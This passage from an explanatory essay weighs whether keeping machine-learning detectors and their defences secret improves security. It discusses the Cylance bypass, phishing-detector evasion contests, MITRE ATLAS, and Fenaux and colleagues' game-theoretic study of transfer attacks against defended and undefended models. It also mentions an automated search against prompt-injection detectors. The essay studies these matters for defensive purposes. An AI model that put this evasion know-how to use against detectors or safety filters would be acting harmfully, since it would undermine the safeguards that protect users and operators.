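Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how hard it is to observe a detector in use. Facebook checks for spam in four layers, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. A spammer whose post disappears usually doesn't know which layer caught it, and Facebook may respond differently to an identical post. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts to learn how the last layer judges content will probably be caught by the first layer for automated activity.

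*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case against the attacks in research papers. One example is an attack on a system that watches for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, has the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 requests in a week. Even with 30% of the log, the success rate for requests meant as cover fell from 100% to 25%, though the rate for the request the attacker wanted fell only from 77% to 70%.

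They add that every evasion attack begins with reconnaissance, which a defender can often see and block. This fits Proofpoint's case, since collecting scores meant sending many messages through the filter. It does not fit Cylance or NeuralHash, because the people who studied them worked on their own machines, which the companies could not observe. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes it difficult to prevent. Many companies do not try to hide their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps with machine learning left the model unprotected.

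Hiding a model may not help much against an attacker with other kinds of knowledge. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, without changing how the pages looked or knowing how the detectors worked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team needed only 320 queries, on average fewer than five for each combination of page and detector, because its two members knew a lot about how web pages work.

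Those two people took 42 days to finish, partly because they waited to see how others were doing. A third-placed contestant working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The competition allowed unlimited attempts and gave a numerical score for each one, which is more help than most phishers get.

More recent evidence comes from ATLAS, which labels techniques as shown feasible by researchers, demonstrated on realistic systems, or used by attackers in real incidents ("realized"). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent phase of work added more than 20 case studies and a filter for these labels. The July 2026 edition labels collecting publicly available models, data and software as realized, but searching technical publications to learn how a target uses AI only as demonstrated. The labels do not measure how often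 attackers use either technique.

### How one skilled attacker helps the rest

A company gains something by keeping its detector private if most attackers rely on simple tricks. Ashkenazy said that his team had also tried to get a product from Cylance's competitor CrowdStrike, but that it was "technically harder to get". They chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. CrowdStrike's restrictions kept its product out of this study, though they may only have led the researchers to study another company's product instead.

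Attackers also have little reason to spend a week reverse engineering a detector if they can get past it by blurring a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detectors.

But that could change as the work gets easier. Apruzzese and colleagues collected their evidence in 2022. By 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated search against prompt-injection detectors could do some of the rewriting that the phishing contestants had done by hand. AI tools that help people read obfuscated code could also shorten studies like the Cylance one.

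Most attackers also don't have to work out a bypass themselves. CERT/CC warned that unsophisticated attackers could apply the Cylance bypass to any malicious program they had, without rewriting it. Skylight Cyber described its method in July 2019 but withheld the name of the game and the text, which it published seven weeks later, on 7 September. Cylance had told the researchers that its business edition was safe, which they could not check, but the bypass still worked on the home edition.

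## Hiding whether a model is defended at all

Cylance, Proofpoint and Apple said publicly that they had detectors but kept the workings private. A company could also hide whether its model has any defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried to measure how much this secrecy helps the defender. Their practical reason was that they see AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI advocating openness about defences.

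The only secret is whether the model is defended, which is a single bit. It matters most to an attacker who relies on transfer, because they must choose a substitute model on which to make adversarial examples.

### Practising on the right kind of model

Fenaux and colleagues collected 190 publicly available image classifiers, taking the defended ones from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to withstand adversarial examples. They dropped nine models that didn't work with every attack, then used 18 of the remaining 181 as substitutes and 163 as targets. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models for CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended models for ImageNet.

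They then ran nine transfer attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On a scale of 0 to 255, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 for CIFAR-10 and up to 4 for ImageNet. The attacker could not query the target and had one attempt per image. Any wrong label counted as an error. The table gives the share of images that the targets labelled incorrectly, which Fenaux and colleagues averaged over the nine attacks.

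| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

In every row, the attacker did better with a substitute of the same kind as the target. For CIFAR-10, matching the substitute to the target improved the attacker's result by 52 percentage points against undefended models but only about six against defended ones.

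These averages include some weak attacks. VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack and one of the stronger ones tested, added 3.4 points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models when the attacker used an undefended substitute, and 17.2 points when the substitute was defended and moderately robust.

The attacker didn't need to know which defence the target used, because a substitute with a different defence could still work well. Fenaux and colleagues tried another ten defended CIFAR-10 models as substitutes, from the least robust to the most, and found no clear link between a substitute's robustness and how well attacks made on it worked against the target.

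### A game with two choices

How much a defender gains by hiding whether its model is defended depends on what the attacker does without that information. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender picks a kind of model and the attacker picks a kind of substitute model. If both choose at once, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the attacker sees the defender's choice before choosing, the two are playing a Stackelberg game.

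Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attack succeeds 80% of the time when the two choices match and 40% of the time when they don't.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Defended | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An attacker who sees the defender's choice will match it and succeed 80% of the time. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin and hides the result, either substitute gives the attacker

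0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

so hiding the choice lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%.

Now suppose the defender announces that it chose by tossing a fair coin. The attacker still succeeds 60% of the time with either substitute, so the announcement doesn't help the attacker. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the coin toss is a public design and its result is a secret one-bit key.

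A defender with worse odds has more reason to keep them secret. If it uses a defended model 70% of the time, an attacker who learns this will practise on a defended model and succeed 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% of the time. A company that always defends its models makes no random choice. It can refuse to say whether they are defended, but an attacker who guesses correctly succeeds 80% of the time.

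In the Stackelberg game that Fenaux and colleagues analyse, the defender has to commit to one kind of model, defended or undefended. They don't consider a defender who chooses at random, publishes the probabilities and keeps the result secret. Such a defender would do exactly as well as in the Nash game, because the game is zero-sum, and the best probabilities in a zero-sum game remain the best when the opponent knows them. The loss of security that the paper attributes to transparency therefore comes from revealing which model was chosen, and a company could avoid it while being open about its policy.

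### What hiding the choice was worth

The measured games are much less balanced than the simplified one. The next table gives the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, using the defended substitute with intermediate robustness.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the attacker will see whether the model is defended, the defender should use a defended model, which gives an error rate of 36.4%. When the choice stays hidden, the defender does best by using an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowers the rate to 36.1%, or about three fewer errors per 1,000 images.

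Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for each of nine attacks on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Hiding the choice helped the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. A real attacker would also choose the best of the nine attacks. Against such an attacker, hiding the choice gained the defender nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet, and to gain those 0.18 points the defender would have to leave its model undefended about 12% of the time.

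This small benefit arises because undefended models make fewer mistakes even without an attack, and the error rates include those mistakes. It does not come from stopping attacks. In the table above, the attack made on a defended substitute adds 10.6 points to the undefended models' normal error rate but only 8.1 points to the defended models'. If only the errors added by the attack count, the defender should always use a defended model and gains nothing by hiding that choice. The same is true on ImageNet when the attacker can choose among all nine attacks.

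Secrecy gave far more protection against an attacker who never considered that the model might be defended. When the attacker used only undefended substitute models, the best of the nine attacks caused errors on 16.9% of images in defended CIFAR-10 models, compared with 29.5% when the attacker could choose any substitute. On ImageNet, the difference was 4.2 points. But an attacker who suspects that the target is defended can start practising on defended models without any leak.

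Researchers have made the same mistake as this attacker. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended substitute models, which made defended models look safer than they were.

### Attackers outside the experiment

An attacker who can't tell whether a model is defended could look for one adversarial example that fools both defended and undefended models. Expectation over transformation similarly looks for one example that works across a defence's random draws. Fenaux and colleagues report no attack developed using defended and undefended models together. In the simplified game, if such an attack succeeded 70% of the time against either kind, the attacker would use it whenever the defender's choice was hidden, and secrecy would lower the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points instead of 20. If it succeeded 80% of the time, secrecy would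 not lower the rate at all.

One of their nine attacks, LGV, already partly achieves this. It continues to train the substitute at a high learning rate before attacking it, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect may weaken the substitute's defence. With a defended substitute, LGV caused errors on 91.9% of images in undefended CIFAR-10 models and 18.7% in defended ones. With an undefended substitute, the figures were 98.4% and 15.3%. Using a defended substitute therefore reduced LGV's success against undefended models only slightly, although other attacks did better than LGV against defended ones.

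The experiment also leaves out attackers who can send queries, on the grounds that a company can limit queries. Even a strict limit may not be enough. LGV's images fool undefended models nearly every time and defended ones about 15% of the time, so an attacker who sees the labels for three or four of these images will usually know which kind of model the service uses. A secret this easy to extract fails Carlini and colleagues' standard for secrets. Drawing a new model for every image would bring back the Nag Factor that Lucas and colleagues described, because the attacker could resubmit an image until an undefended model judged it.

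Fenaux and colleagues expect a larger benefit from mixing several defences that fail in different ways. In the simplified game, if the defender secretly picks one of five kinds of model with equal probability, and attacks succeed 80% of the time against the kind they were made on and 40% of the time against the others, the overall success rate would fall to 48%. They did not test such a mixture, and the benefit could be smaller in practice because the attacks they made on one defended model worked on many others with different defences.

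### Swire's model of when secrecy helps

People in computer security had argued about disclosure for decades before anyone measured it in this way. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) begins with two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships". He then sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

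| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure helps defenders when outsiders can find faults, or when many separate users need to learn about a fix and there is no way to tell only them. An army gains less from disclosure because it knows who its own people are and can order them to repair a weakness.

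How much attackers gain from disclosure depends largely on what they could find out anyway. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but it stops working once trespassers can come back, learn where it is and tell each other, all of which computers make easy. The draft mentions that the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its systems each month.

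Swire also imagines a program that a hacker could try to break into in 12 ways, 11 of which freeze the program permanently. A hacker with only one copy would be taking a serious risk, but one with many copies can try all 12 ways and publish the one that works.

In this model, repeated attacks don't weaken all secrets equally. A defender who moves the pits at random every night makes each attack a first attack again. Secret keys have a similar effect, because an eavesdropper who obtains one person's key still can't read messages to anyone else. An intruder can also walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. Swire therefore thinks secrecy remains useful for surveillance and intrusion detection even when attacks are frequent. On this view, secrecy is more useful for a detector that records alarms silently than for one that visibly rejects each attack.

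In the experiment by Fenaux and colleagues, hiding the defender's choice achieved almost nothing, because one of the two options was nearly always better and the attacker could easily guess it. This happened even though the attacker had only one attempt and learned nothing from it, which should be close to ideal for secrecy. Swire's factors help to predict how long a secret will last, but its value while it lasts also depends on whether the defender has several good options to choose between.

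When Swire posted the paper to a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system (*Security & Obscurity*, Aitel, 2004). That distinction separates Cylance's detector, which ran on customers' machines, from the second hash that Apple planned to keep on its servers.

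Aitel also objected to the comparison with physical security, because people can see when a chair has been stolen but may not know when someone has broken into their computer. This is a serious problem for a defence that relies on a secret, since the owner may go on trusting the secret long after an attacker has copied it. Another reader, Barry Fitzgerald, argued that nobody can hide a secret indefinitely if it interests people enough to look for it. Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) accepts Kerckhoffs's assumption for ciphers and describes the paper as a study of how far that assumption applies elsewhere.

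The model is also hard to use for making decisions. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* praises the paper but calls it "semi-mathematical", since it ranks its factors as high or low without numbers. A defender who underestimates how much attackers learn from each attempt will keep a secret for too long.

### The case for openness

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue for what they call security by transparency. They concede that attackers may have to work harder if a company builds the best protection it can and then doesn't publish the design. But they object to relying on this secrecy, and to its effect on the quality of a design over time.

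They argue that, because no one can build a perfectly secure system, designers should make their assumptions explicit by stating which attackers a system is meant to stop and which it is not. Others can then test those assumptions, and users can tell where the system is unsuitable. If an assumption turns out to be false, everyone who relied on it can find out quickly.

Outsiders also find faults that the designers missed. Hall and colleagues give anonymised data as an example. Companies and governments once removed names from personal records and considered them safe to publish. Researchers then identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released. These demonstrations made organisations more careful, and theorists developed differential privacy, which lets a data owner calculate certain risks of identification. If the researchers had kept their methods secret, the records would have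 been just as easy to identify, and fewer people would have known.

The usual reply is that attackers also benefit from published faults and need only one. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument by Anderson that a large number of rarely found flaws favours the attacker. If a program has 1,000 flaws and volunteers find and repair 900, an attacker still has 100 to choose from. The paper's own data on the operating systems Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 showed flaws declining much more slowly than an earlier study had found.

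This reply is partly convincing for adversarial examples, where a published attack often comes with no known fix. But designers also learn from outside testing that a fix is needed, as Shan and colleagues did from Carlini's attack on their trapdoors.

Secrecy may also serve purposes other than security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes keeping secrets to stop attackers from keeping them to beat competitors, for example by protecting trade secrets. In the 2001 draft, Swire expects companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, and government agencies to do the same because they face no market test. A vendor's claim that its detector must stay secret is therefore weak evidence that the secrecy makes customers safer.

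Hall and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty that they think has no good parallel in computer security. Many AI systems optimise a measurable stand-in for what their designers want, and people can exploit that measure more easily once they know what it is. Publishing the measure can make the system less useful, but outside testers who cannot see it will have an incomplete picture of how the system behaves.

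They do not ask companies to publish everything. For newly discovered flaws, they favour disclosure in stages, where the finder tells the developer first and the public later. This gives the developer time to prepare a repair before most attackers hear of the flaw. It works best when the developer can deliver the repair quickly, which is harder when the repair means retraining a model.
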